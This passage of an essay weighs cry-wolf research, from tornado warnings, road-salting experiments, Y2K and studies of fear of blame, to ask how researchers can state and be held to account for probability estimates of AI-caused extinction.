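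However, the people in the survey didn't seem to know their county's false-alarm ratio. Asked to rate how frequent false alarms were in their area from 1 to 10, about 65 percent answered 1 or 2, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. Their ratings also had no reliable relationship to the county's actual ratio once the researchers allowed for other factors. A ratio that people hadn't noticed seems unlikely to have discouraged them from taking shelter. High-ratio counties may differ in some other way that affects sheltering, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

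Four later surveys found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned about 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States, where most tornado deaths occur. On average, people thought 39 percent of local tornado warnings were false alarms, but the true average for their counties was about 87 percent. The actual false alarm rate did not predict whether they had taken protective action. These surveys were large enough that an effect as big as the one in the 2015 study should have been visible.

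People who *thought* false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had taken action. Lim and colleagues call this puzzling, but people who have taken shelter for nothing may remember false alarms better than those who stayed put. If so, taking shelter makes false alarms seem more common, rather than the other way around.

About 58 percent of respondents agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38 percent agreed that it would make them second-guess future warnings. They reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. But people tend to describe themselves as sensible in surveys, and they may not know how they would react to a real warning.

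The evidence on tornadoes is therefore mixed. The study with the most alarming result used data on real deaths but didn't observe anyone's behavior, and the most reassuring one relied on self-reports. False alarms probably weaken people's response somewhat, but the effect is too small or too variable to appear in every study. Research on other hazards is no more settled. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing by the UCL Warning Research Centre, concludes that warnings of hazards with many false alarms have become less effective at getting people to act in advance.

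Warnings about AI also differ from tornado warnings in two ways that probably make false alarms more damaging. Sheltering from a tornado takes half an hour, whereas halting AI development would be far more disruptive. People in tornado country also know that tornadoes are real because they have seen the wreckage, in person or on television, while nobody has seen an AI catastrophe.

### What people think went wrong

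Trainor and colleagues also asked people what a false alarm is. More than 80 percent understood that it meant a predicted event that didn't happen, but they disagreed about whether anyone was to blame. Some thought the forecasters had good reason to issue the warning and the storm had changed. Others thought the warning had been unjustified from the start, and one said of forecasters that "they lied to us". People who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer.

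New Zealand had two disputes over emergency declarations in 2026. In June, the city of Wellington declared an emergency and ordered evacuations because forecasters expected huge waves. The waves came, reaching about 10 meters at one buoy, but they did little damage on shore, and critics asked whether the warning had been an overreaction. In April, several councils had declared emergencies ahead of a cyclone, but one mayor refused, suggesting that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, think that people in such cases are more tired of the institutions that issue warnings than of the warnings themselves. They say research generally finds that false alarms don't make people less likely to respond, as long as they understand the basis for the warning.

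That condition is hard to meet for AI. A meteorologist can show people the storm on a radar map and explain afterward why it turned. A researcher who gives a 10 percent chance of extinction has only arguments to show, and other experts dispute them. YouGov's polls also show a widening gap between liberals and conservatives in the United States over the danger. If a forecast AI disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster may therefore lose little trust among people who already agree with her, and a great deal among the rest.

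### Warnings with and without a probability

Experiments can vary the number of false alarms while holding everything else constant. In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, students decided whether to salt a town's roads to prevent ice on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 1,000/5,000, or 20 percent, because the expected loss from not salting was then at least $1,000.

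Each night the students saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer on whether to salt. The computer recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing was at least 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on the student. Half of the students who got advice also saw the chance of freezing. All of them rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6.

| Cutoff for advising salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
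|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 2.57 | 2.94 |

The best possible advice used a cutoff of 20 percent, and on almost two-thirds of the nights when it recommended salt, there was no freeze. A weather service could have raised the cutoff to 40 percent to reduce false alarms, but the computer would then have missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights.

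Trust tended to be higher when there were fewer false alarms, but raising the cutoff from 20 to 30 percent didn't significantly change how much students trusted the forecasts, how well they decided or how often they followed the advice. Showing them the chance of freezing had more effect. With the cutoff at 20 percent, students who saw it followed the advice more often, and their decisions had an expected cost of $991 a night, compared with $1,050 for those who saw only the advice. Across all the cutoffs, students who saw the chance of freezing also trusted the forecasts slightly more, at 2.74 compared with 2.49 on a scale that goes up to 6.

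A student who reads the advice "salt the roads" and wakes to a mild morning has reason to think the computer was wrong. If she had also read that the chance of freezing was 25 percent, she would have had reason to expect a mild morning.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found something similar in a game with more abstract choices. In each of 100 rounds, students either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. Those who got only recommendations were less willing to depart from their usual choice when advised to, apparently because earlier recommendations had sounded certain and then turned out badly. This was less of a problem for students who got probabilities. Recommendations worked better when the right choice was the usual one, and a forecast that gave both had most of the advantages of each. Explaining how the recommendations followed from the probabilities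 did not work as well as showing students the probabilities.

Stating a probability helps people forgive a false alarm, but in the road experiments it also made students less likely to act at some chances close to Hinton's 10 to 20 percent. In an earlier version of the task, salting was worthwhile at any chance of freezing above 17 percent. Students who saw probabilities made better decisions overall than those who saw only a temperature forecast, but they salted less often on nights with a chance between about 17 and 23 percent. They seem to have thought a one-in-five chance was too low to justify spending $1,000. A later group saw both the probability and advice to salt, and made this mistake about as often as students who had neither.

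### When the warning prevents the disaster

Sometimes people prevent a disaster by heeding a warning, and the warning then looks mistaken. The better the precaution worked, the less evidence there is that it was needed. Eaves and colleagues write that sound precautions can be indistinguishable from overreaction.

The most familiar example is the Y2K bug. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they couldn't distinguish 2000 from 1900. In the lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the British software engineer Thomas (2017) recalls that people in the 1990s feared that power and water supplies would fail at midnight on January 1, 2000, that planes might fail in flight, and that bank records would vanish. Preparations cost around $300 billion worldwide, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*. The date passed with only minor problems,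 and many people came to believe that the bug was a myth "invented by rapacious consultants", in the words of the page announcing Thomas's lecture.

Defenders of the Y2K preparations say the new year was quiet because of them. By the time the public became alarmed, programmers had been repairing old software for more than a decade. An international center under the United Nations tracked each country's progress, and the United States and Russia worked together so that a glitch in either country's early-warning system wouldn't set off a nuclear launch. Governments knew how to fix the problem and were fairly confident well before 2000 that they had done so.

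The Australian economist John Quiggin accepts that the Y2K bug existed but thinks most of the money spent on it was wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he calls the spending "unproductive or, at least, misdirected". In *An echo of Y2K* (Crooked Timber, 2009), he points out that many organizations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they had finished repairs, and that none had serious problems. Many countries and businesses that had ignored the bug also came through safely. In *Y2K*, he describes the skeptics' alternative, which was to treat Y2K like other bugs and fix programs only after they failed, except in critical systems where exact timing mattered.

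One detailed check of the systems at Cambridge University supports him. It found that none of the bugs discovered by then would have seriously affected the university's work, even if everyone had ignored them until January 2000. The university had more than 150 departments, colleges and institutes. It treated patients, operated aircraft and ran large laboratories, so its computers were not used only for office work.

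The countries that did little are the best evidence on either side, because they show roughly what would have happened without the precautions. The comparison is imperfect, since some had fewer computers to go wrong and all of them could use software that American and European companies had already repaired. Having fewer computers is a less convincing explanation for South Korea, which was already highly computerized and which The Conversation mentions, along with Russia, as a country that critics cite. Both sides could be partly right. Repairs to air traffic control and banking may have prevented serious harm, while much of the $300 billion went on systems that someone could have fixed in an afternoon in January.

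With a forecast of 10 percent, it is even harder to tell a prevented disaster from one that was never coming. Suppose a pandemic has a 10 percent chance of happening, and a vaccine program cuts that to 5 percent. In 100 such cases, we would expect 5 pandemics and 95 quiet outcomes. In 90 of those 95, nothing would have happened anyway, and in the other 5 the program prevented a pandemic. Someone who says after a quiet outcome that the program was unnecessary will be right about 95 percent of the time, even if the program was an excellent use of money.

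If governments slow AI development because of warnings like Hubinger's, and no catastrophe follows, people will have the same argument with less evidence. They will have no equivalent of South Korea, because a catastrophe that kills everyone would not spare the countries that took precautions.

### Fear of blame

Experts can foresee this, and some may decide to say nothing. In 2024, the psychologist Lucius Caviola and three colleagues reported ten studies, with 5,342 participants in total, on whether fear of looking foolish stops people from warning about unlikely disasters.

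In the first, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks who believed there was a 5 percent chance that an extremely dangerous new virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions of people and do billions of dollars of damage, but if it never emerged, the money would be wasted. The vaccine would be worth its cost at almost any value placed on millions of lives.

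Half of the participants learned that the warning would carry their name, and the other half that it would be anonymous. Both groups were assured that decision-makers would take it seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 for a public warning and 5.25 for an anonymous one, while concern about blame averaged 4.12 and 2.90, respectively. Fear of blame made people less willing to warn, but they were still somewhat willing in both cases.

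The researchers then tested whether this fear is worse when the danger is unlikely. They asked 539 Americans to imagine warning about a storm with either a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 percent chance of killing 1 million. The expected number of deaths is about a million in both cases. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to make the warning anonymous when the disaster was unlikely (3.67) than when it was almost certain (3.24). They also expected more blame in the unlikely case. The 381 Chinese participants were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity in both cases.

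The unlikely storm was also a hundred times deadlier, and people may fear looking hysterical when they warn of 100 million deaths, whatever the probability. Because expected deaths were kept equal, the effect of the low probability can't be separated from the effect of the death toll. Comparing a 1 percent chance with a 99 percent chance of the same storm would separate them, although warning people would then be far more important in the 99 percent case.

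Participants in two of the studies were people who might have to issue warnings themselves. In one, 498 elected local officials in the United States imagined writing a newspaper article about a threat to their town's revenue. They favored anonymity more when the threat was a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million than when it was a 99 percent chance of losing $1 million, but the difference was only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the other, 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences imagined warning society and the government about risks from AI over the next five years. They were more worried about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe risk (an average of 3.56) than of a likely but moderate one (2.96), even though they were told that both were equally important to prepare for.

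These fears seem to be justified. Because of outcome bias, people think less of a decision that turned out badly. In another of the studies, they considered a warning less justifiable if the danger hadn't occurred. Judges and lawyers did the same, although their profession requires them to assess what a person could have known at the time.

People were much more willing to warn about an unlikely disaster if others had already done so, since they would then share the blame. The first person to speak therefore takes the greatest risk, but also does the most good by making it easier for the next person to speak. In a computer simulation by Caviola and his colleagues, a few people with unusually high estimates, or with little concern for their reputation, could start a cascade of warnings. The events of September 2026 looked much like this. Hubinger and Marks spoke up after Coxon resigned, although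 Hinton had spoken up years before any of them.

A cascade like this can also distort the public's picture of what experts think. If the researchers with the highest estimates are the most likely to speak, people will hear more from those who estimate 50 percent than from those who estimate 5 percent. When the catastrophe doesn't happen by the expected date, the whole field will seem to have exaggerated, although most of its members gave lower estimates or none at all.

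Caviola and his colleagues found that people were more willing to warn of a danger when there was objective evidence of it, such as an asteroid that anyone could see. In Study 9, people read about someone who had warned of a risk that didn't occur. They considered the warner more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warning had said that the risk was unlikely but still worth addressing.

That result is compatible with Collins and Mandel's experiments, in which an adviser who said "unlikely" kept more credibility after a non-event than one who gave a number. Those experiments compared two ways of stating a low chance, while Study 9 compared stating it with leaving it out. Together they suggest that people will judge a warner more favorably after a non-event if she made clear that the danger would probably not arrive, and that she may do best by saying "unlikely". However, that word also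 leaves listeners least sure what she meant.

All the warnings in these studies were imaginary, and an AI researcher's situation may be quite different. In some parts of the field, colleagues would think less of someone who didn't take the risk seriously. An employee of an AI company may worry more about her job than about what the public will say in ten years.

### The charge that AI safety advocates have cried wolf

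Some people think that those who warn about AI have already lost credibility in this way. At a conference in late 2024, the investor Sarah Guo dismissed fears of human extinction by saying that people had once expected trains, electricity and every other new technology to end the world. On the same panel, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing AI systems and none had ended the world.

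Guo's claim is about technology in general and Roose's is about particular AI systems. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes in support of AI safety, examined both claims. She found that Victorian doctors had feared "railway madness", an insanity supposedly caused by the speed and jolting of trains. New Yorkers in the 1880s feared overhead electric wires, with good reason, after one killed a telegraph worker in public. But she could find no credible person who had thought that trains or electricity would end the world. In 2008, a man sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists almost unanimously told him he was wrong. By contrast, many of the warnings about AI come from leading experts in the field.

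To test Roose's complaint, she asked on Twitter for a specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false. People sent her several cases, none of which she thought met that standard:

- In 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, an early language model, over fears of misuse. Critics remember this as a claim that the model was too dangerous to release, but the worry was about misinformation and other small-scale harms, not the end of the world.
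- In 2023, The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict rules for a class of models that it said could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. The class began at 10²³ operations, a measure of the computing used to train a model. Companies had already released models above that level without disaster.
- The protest group StopAI had supposedly said that every model above the same level risked causing a rapid human extinction, and later removed the statement from its website. Hastings-Woodhouse couldn't confirm this, but said that it wouldn't surprise her and that it was the clearest case of crying wolf on the list.
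- Critics often name Yudkowsky, who has said that AI could improve itself into something uncontrollable at almost any time but has declined to say when.
- Some people also accuse Hinton. In 2023 he predicted AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast has until 2043.

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that proposing a rule for a certain kind of model isn't the same as predicting that such models will cause a disaster. A city that requires smoke alarms in every apartment isn't forecasting a fire in each one. She still thinks The Future Society set its level too low, and that such proposals add to the impression of false alarms. Her search for failed predictions was limited because fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, and most of her followers probably shared her views and may have been slow to supply embarrassing examples. But people who accuse others of false alarms have a strong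 incentive to quote a failed prediction if they know of one, and she found none quoted in the articles and posts she examined.

Katja Grace, who led the largest survey of AI researchers, thinks it is a mistake for safety advocates to hurry to deny that they ever raised a false alarm. Doing so accepts that raising one would be shameful. The boy in the fable lied, but people now use "crying wolf" for any honest alarm that comes to nothing. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as running up the hill for no reason, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack.

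If the threshold for taking a precaution is a 1 percent chance of disaster, a good lookout will often give false alarms, and warnings given at exactly 1 percent will be false 99 times in 100. For the same reason, LeClerc and Joslyn's computer gave false alarms on most of the nights when it advised salting the roads.

Grace's arithmetic assumes that the villagers still respond to the hundredth alarm. If 2 percent of those still responding stopped after each false alarm, only about 13 percent would respond after 99 of them, so it matters whether the cry-wolf effect is real. The number of alarms worth raising also depends heavily on the precaution. No country could halt its AI industry 99 times, though a village could send people up a hill that often. If a long halt does a tenth as much damage as the catastrophe would, Grace's rule allows only nine false alarms for each real one.

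In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander discusses repeated warnings about an approaching danger. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. His doctor warns that 100 milligrams may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Every drug is poisonous at some dose, so surviving the smaller doses did not show that a larger one was safe.

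Alexander thinks critics of AI safety reason like the patient. They say advocates worried about models trained with 10²³ operations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵, and were wrong every time. He replies that AI will almost certainly become dangerous at some level of ability. Since nobody knows which level, he thinks it makes sense to check at each step, and that most checks will find nothing.

The comparison with a drug assumes part of what is in dispute. Everyone agrees that a large enough dose of anything will kill a person, but people like LeCun dispute that a capable enough AI would kill everyone. Alexander's own examples of danger are milder, such as AI that can hack important systems or help terrorists, and few people would deny that AI can become dangerous in those ways. His argument shows that past releases can't prove the next model safe, but it doesn't show that the eventual danger is extinction.

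### Holding a warner to account

Critics of these replies can object that if a false alarm never counts against the person who raised it, nobody can tell a careful warner from a careless one. Anyone could warn every year of a 10 percent chance of disaster and, after each quiet year, claim to have said it probably wouldn't happen. Stating a low probability reduced the blame in Caviola's Study 9, but it would protect a fraud just as well as an honest expert. Grace acknowledges that warners shouldn't get "plausible deniability for arbitrarily many alarms".

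Alexander argues that when a disaster doesn't happen, people should lose trust in the person who warned of it faster the higher the probability she gave. He imagines a woman called Penny Panic who warns before each election that the Republicans might abolish democracy if they win. Each time they win and don't, people should lose a little trust in her if she gave a 2 percent chance, and much more if she gave 98 percent. Suppose she says 90 percent, and a listener who thinks the chance is practically zero considers her equally likely to be right. His estimate should start at 45 percent and fall to 0.09 percent after three Republican wins that leave democracy in place.

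He also distinguishes Penny's case from the doctor's. The risk from a drug rises with every dose, but the risk of democracy ending doesn't rise with every election, so Penny can't claim that her earlier warnings were just early. Someone who warns about AI can make that claim, because AI systems keep getting more capable.

Listeners can fairly lose trust in a forecaster in proportion to the stated probability, but at 10 percent this happens extremely slowly. Suppose one forecaster says that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction in each decade, and another says the chance is zero. A listener who initially finds them equally credible would need 22 decades without extinction before the evidence favored the second by ten to one. If the first had said 90 percent, one decade would have been enough. So a moderate forecast of extinction is almost impossible to discredit within a human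 lifetime, even when it is badly wrong.

The problem is worse if the forecaster, like Hubinger, is mainly worried about future models. Harmless releases in 2026, however many there are, don't count against that view, and he could consistently still hold it in 2030, so critics can fairly ask what would change his mind.

One solution is to collect many smaller forecasts from the same person. Grace suggests keeping detailed records of what a person or movement has predicted, with a proper score for each prediction. The doctor's warnings would be easy to score if he had put a number on each dose. If he had given a 30 percent chance of serious harm at each of ten doses, and his numbers were right, the patient would have had only about a 3 percent chance of taking all ten safely. A researcher who gives a 10 percent chance of disaster for each new AI model could be tested 22 times within a few years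 instead of over 22 decades. Most people accused of crying wolf about AI gave no number for the models they warned about, so nobody can now work out how much trust they should have lost.

Anonymity would make this kind of record harder to keep. Caviola and his colleagues suggest that institutions let experts warn anonymously, while publishing their estimates, their evidence and some information about their expertise. That would reduce experts' fear of blame, but listeners couldn't check whether the same person had already given ten warnings that no disaster followed. An institution could solve this by giving each expert a permanent pseudonym and recording their scores under it.

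A forecaster can also commit to predictions about the steps that must come before a catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote around the start of 2025 that it would be fair to accuse the AI safety community of crying wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity hadn't emerged within ten years at most. This tests only part of the case, because such AI could arrive on schedule and do no harm, and its arrival wouldn't show whether the chance of catastrophe had been 10 percent or 1 percent. But the deadline is soon enough that her current critics can hold her to it if such AI hasn't arrived by 2035.

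## How to state an estimate of AI risk

A researcher who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone could warn people without mentioning the number. Several writers urged researchers to do this after Hubinger posted his estimate in September 2026. If these writers are right, wording the estimate better won't help, because the mistake is publishing a number at all.

### The case against publishing a number

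When Anthropic's head of alignment science says "10%", most people outside the field will assume that an expert worked it out from evidence. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that neither the evidence nor the expertise exists. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists arguing about COVID could at least compare it with earlier outbreaks. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says it relies on the speaker's reputation instead of data.

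In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) recalls a university prank in which he and some friends told a room full of students that a virus was spreading through their computers. People yanked out cables and lost work just before finals, and some didn't believe him when he admitted he had made it up. Cantrill, who now builds computers, thinks Coxon and Hubinger have done something similar on a larger scale. He argues that because the public has to trust experts about technology, experts who raise an alarm must bring evidence to match it. Otherwise the fear spreads by itself, and people start to treat the number of frightened experts as evidence.

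*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. A forecaster can count past cases, derive the number from a theory, or ask people to trust her judgment. For asteroids, counting and theory are enough, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rare large ones. For AI, there are no past extinctions to count and no accepted theory of how the technology and its governance will develop, so forecasters can rely only on judgment.

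Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a track record can support that judgment. Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to forecasting extinction, and the usual scores hardly penalize people who overstate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with one common score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

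Those huge numbers depend on the mix of questions, since her flaw affects only one forecast in a hundred. A checker could instead ask only about events with a negligible chance. If none of 300 such events happened, that result would be about 20 times as likely under a forecast of practically zero for each event as under a forecast of 1 percent. Such a test can identify people who exaggerate rare risks in general, but it can't show whether they exaggerate this one.

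The same gap affects forecasts by AI systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to unusual ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of four leading models' estimates of the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe. The estimates for 2050 range from 1.5 to 7.5 percent, and a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show which estimate is closest to the truth.

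Narayanan and Kapoor also object to how people use the figures. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They say experts turn vague fears into "pseudo-precise numbers" and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears. They add that a government owes the people it restricts an explanation they can examine, which a hunch can't provide. They don't object to academics forecasting extinction, and they think forecasts of nearer milestones can be useful for policy.

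### What happens without the number

Gold would let a researcher say that AI "poses serious risks" without giving a number, but to say that, she must already have decided that the chance is large enough to mention. Her listeners don't learn how large she thinks it is, just as readers of Kent's "serious possibility" didn't learn what chance he had in mind.

If Khan had said only that she was an optimist, readers would not have known that she saw about a 15 percent chance of disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor also needed a number to explain how odd it was to call this optimism. They wrote that 15 percent was about a thousand times higher than any estimate they would call techno-optimist, which puts their own limit near 0.015 percent.

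They prefer the bluntness of a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, although they reject its content. The statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and gave no probability. Readers can clearly tell what the signers want, but people who put the risk at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both sign it, and they would probably disagree over a proposal for a long halt to AI development.

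Unreliable estimates aren't a reason for inaction either. One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that restricting AI is unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a judgment about an event with no past cases. They argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable rule for governments, but it doesn't help a researcher decide what to say when a reporter asks how worried she is.

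The critics are more convincing when they argue that an estimate can seem more authoritative than it is. A bare "10%" from an Anthropic scientist sounds like a measurement. A researcher could correct that impression by saying that the figure is her own judgment and how much other experts disagree. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less.

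Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks whether swapping p(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't ask whether people would do their computing on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast would have been little use without that answer. A p(doom) likewise leaves out how the disaster would happen and what might prevent it, which is a good reason to include both with the number.

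### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, thinks a probability is the wrong tool when ignorance is the main source of uncertainty. Someone rolling an ordinary die knows what is on each side and is unsure only how it will land. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You can then ask three questions about the next roll:

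- How strong is the evidence for a star? You know of one star among six sides, so your *belief* is 1/6, or about 17 percent.
- How far does the evidence leave room for a star? You can rule out only the two blank sides, so the *plausibility* is 4/6, or about 67 percent.
- How probable is a star? One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so 1/3, or about 33 percent, is a reasonable estimate.

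Belief and plausibility differ here because you haven't seen the other three sides. If you looked at them, all three answers would be the same.

Lohn suggests that AI experts give three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty of catastrophe (*C*), their certainty of no catastrophe (*N*) and their ignorance (*I*). For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is *C*, plausibility is *C* + *I*, and Lohn calculates the probability as

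*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

Two experts could both say "25 percent" and mean very different things by it.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| [*C*, *N*, *I*] | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
| *C* / (*C* + *N*) | 0.25 / 1 | 0.001 / 0.004 |
| Probability | 25% | 25% |
| Belief | 25% | 0.1% |
| Plausibility | 25% | 99.7% |

Experts A and B both estimate a 25% chance of catastrophe. A claims to know everything relevant, like someone who has seen every side of a four-sided die and found a star on one. B has almost no evidence, and the little she has suggests odds of three to one against catastrophe. A government should care about the difference, because more research would barely change A's estimate but could move B's to almost any value.

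The three numbers might also show what people disagree about. Lohn cites a study in which skeptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent. Both groups could have held the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05 percent, if the skeptics had much stronger evidence against it. The groups' stated reasons suggest that their beliefs differed, but nobody asked them the extra question that would have settled it.

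Expert B's 25 percent would become 40 percent if she raised *C* from 0.001 to 0.002. The formula also divides her ignorance in the same proportion as her evidence. Someone who instead divided it evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would get 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50 percent. It is therefore hard to say that B has a probability at all. This supports Lohn's complaint about single numbers, but it is also a reason not to convert his three numbers back into a p(doom).

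Combining several experts' estimates causes more trouble. Suppose one expert is 15 percent certain of catastrophe and another, with independent evidence, is 20 percent certain. If both attribute the remaining percentage to ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 percent. If both treat it as certainty that no catastrophe will occur, one standard rule gives 4 percent. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming.

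He expects the terms to catch on because people already use the words "belief" and "plausibility", but that familiarity could mislead readers. In everyday English, a plausible story is one that sounds convincing, so a reader who hears that extinction has a plausibility of 99.7 percent may think experts are almost sure of it. Expert B meant only that she had hardly any evidence against it. Lohn says high plausibility figures may "motivate more aggressive policy action", but they could do so because people misunderstand them.

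Lohn reports no test with lay readers, and he writes that he has yet to see belief and plausibility explored for AI risk. Researchers could test the method by giving some people the three numbers and others the single probability. They could ask both groups how likely the expert thinks the catastrophe is, and whether money should go to a precaution or to finding out more. If most people who saw Expert B's numbers answered "almost certain", the method would be unsuitable for newspapers, even if analysts found it useful.

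Lohn's simpler proposal, which needs no mathematics, is that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. An expert could answer each question in a sentence, and readers would have no new terms to misinterpret.

### Giving only a lower bound

Hubinger gave a minimum, "more than 10 percent", rather than a best estimate. A minimum is easier to defend and may be enough to justify a precaution. Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, had criticized this practice years earlier. One of his examples was Holden Karnofsky's 2016 statement that AI had at least a 10 percent chance of transforming the world within 20 years. Bensinger complained that readers of such statements never learn the author's actual estimate and anchor on the lowest figure the author considers reasonable. He argued that if many people state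 only minimums, the public gets a badly skewed picture of the field's views.

Experiments on similar phrases complicate Bensinger's impression. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research by Hohle and Teigen on climate forecasts, in which "more than" a given chance drew people's attention to the event happening, while "less than" drew it to the event not happening. Teigen's 2022 review, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, compares this to describing a lecture audience, where "more than 100" students suggests an almost full hall and "less than 150" suggests empty seats, though both could describe the same lecture.

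"More than 10 percent" may therefore anchor people on a low number and still sound alarming. It isn't clear which effect is stronger for a forecast about AI. The review also reports that speakers seem to agree more when they both give a lower limit or both give an upper limit. Two researchers who both put the risk between 5 and 20 percent would sound as if they disagreed if one said "more than 5 percent" and the other said "less than 20 percent".

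A minimum is also almost impossible to score. Hubinger's minimum is compatible with both 11 percent and 95 percent, which would have Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.90 if no catastrophe occurred. A speaker can avoid this by adding a best estimate, as in "about 15 percent, and I'd be surprised if it were below 10".

Minimums work better for describing a group, because they can be reported with the share of people whose estimates were at least that high. According to elmerdata, in *The Fault Beneath Silicon Valley*, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A reader can tell from this that many researchers are worried and that about half or more gave a lower figure.

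### What a full statement contains

A complete forecast has up to eight parts, and the evidence for including them is much stronger for some than for others. In the table, "tested" means experiments have compared such wordings, though for dangers other than human extinction. "Inferred" means the advice is based on research into a related problem.

| Part | Example | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
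| Event | "AI kills nearly everyone" | Inferred from rain forecasts |
| Time horizon | "by the end of 2036" | Inferred from flood risks |
| Assumed policies | "if governments pass no new laws" | Untested |
| Number before the word | "10 percent, so unlikely" | Tested with a volcanic eruption |
| Range | "between 3 and 25 percent" | Tested, with mixed results |
| Evidence behind it | "this is my own judgment" | Inferred from hazard warnings |
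| Action it justifies | "so require outside safety tests" | Inferred from decisions about icy roads |
| How to judge it later | "this will probably not happen" | Tested with imaginary warnings; specific milestones untested |

"Doom" is a poor name for an event because people use it for different outcomes. More careful phrases can also be vague. When Samuel Marks warned of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", Benthall (2026) asked what those outcomes could be, in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. Even specialists sometimes replace one event with another. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes to Dario Amodei a 25 percent chance of human extinction, although he had told Axios only that things might go "really, really badly".

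The institute defines its own main event much more carefully, as a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. Writing "at least 800 million deaths" instead would keep readers from confusing the death toll with the probability.

The date can change a forecast's apparent size enormously. The institute's four models gave these median chances of a catastrophe caused by AI:

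| Period | Chance |
|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% |
| By the end of 2100 | 12.3% |

Someone can quote the top row to calm people or the bottom row to frighten them. A calendar year is also safer than "within the next decade", because the decade's end date moves each time someone repeats the phrase. Shendruk wrote that Hubinger's forecast was for 2030. Flood research supports giving the risk over a longer period as well as per year, since people rated a flood as riskier when they read the chance over 40 years.

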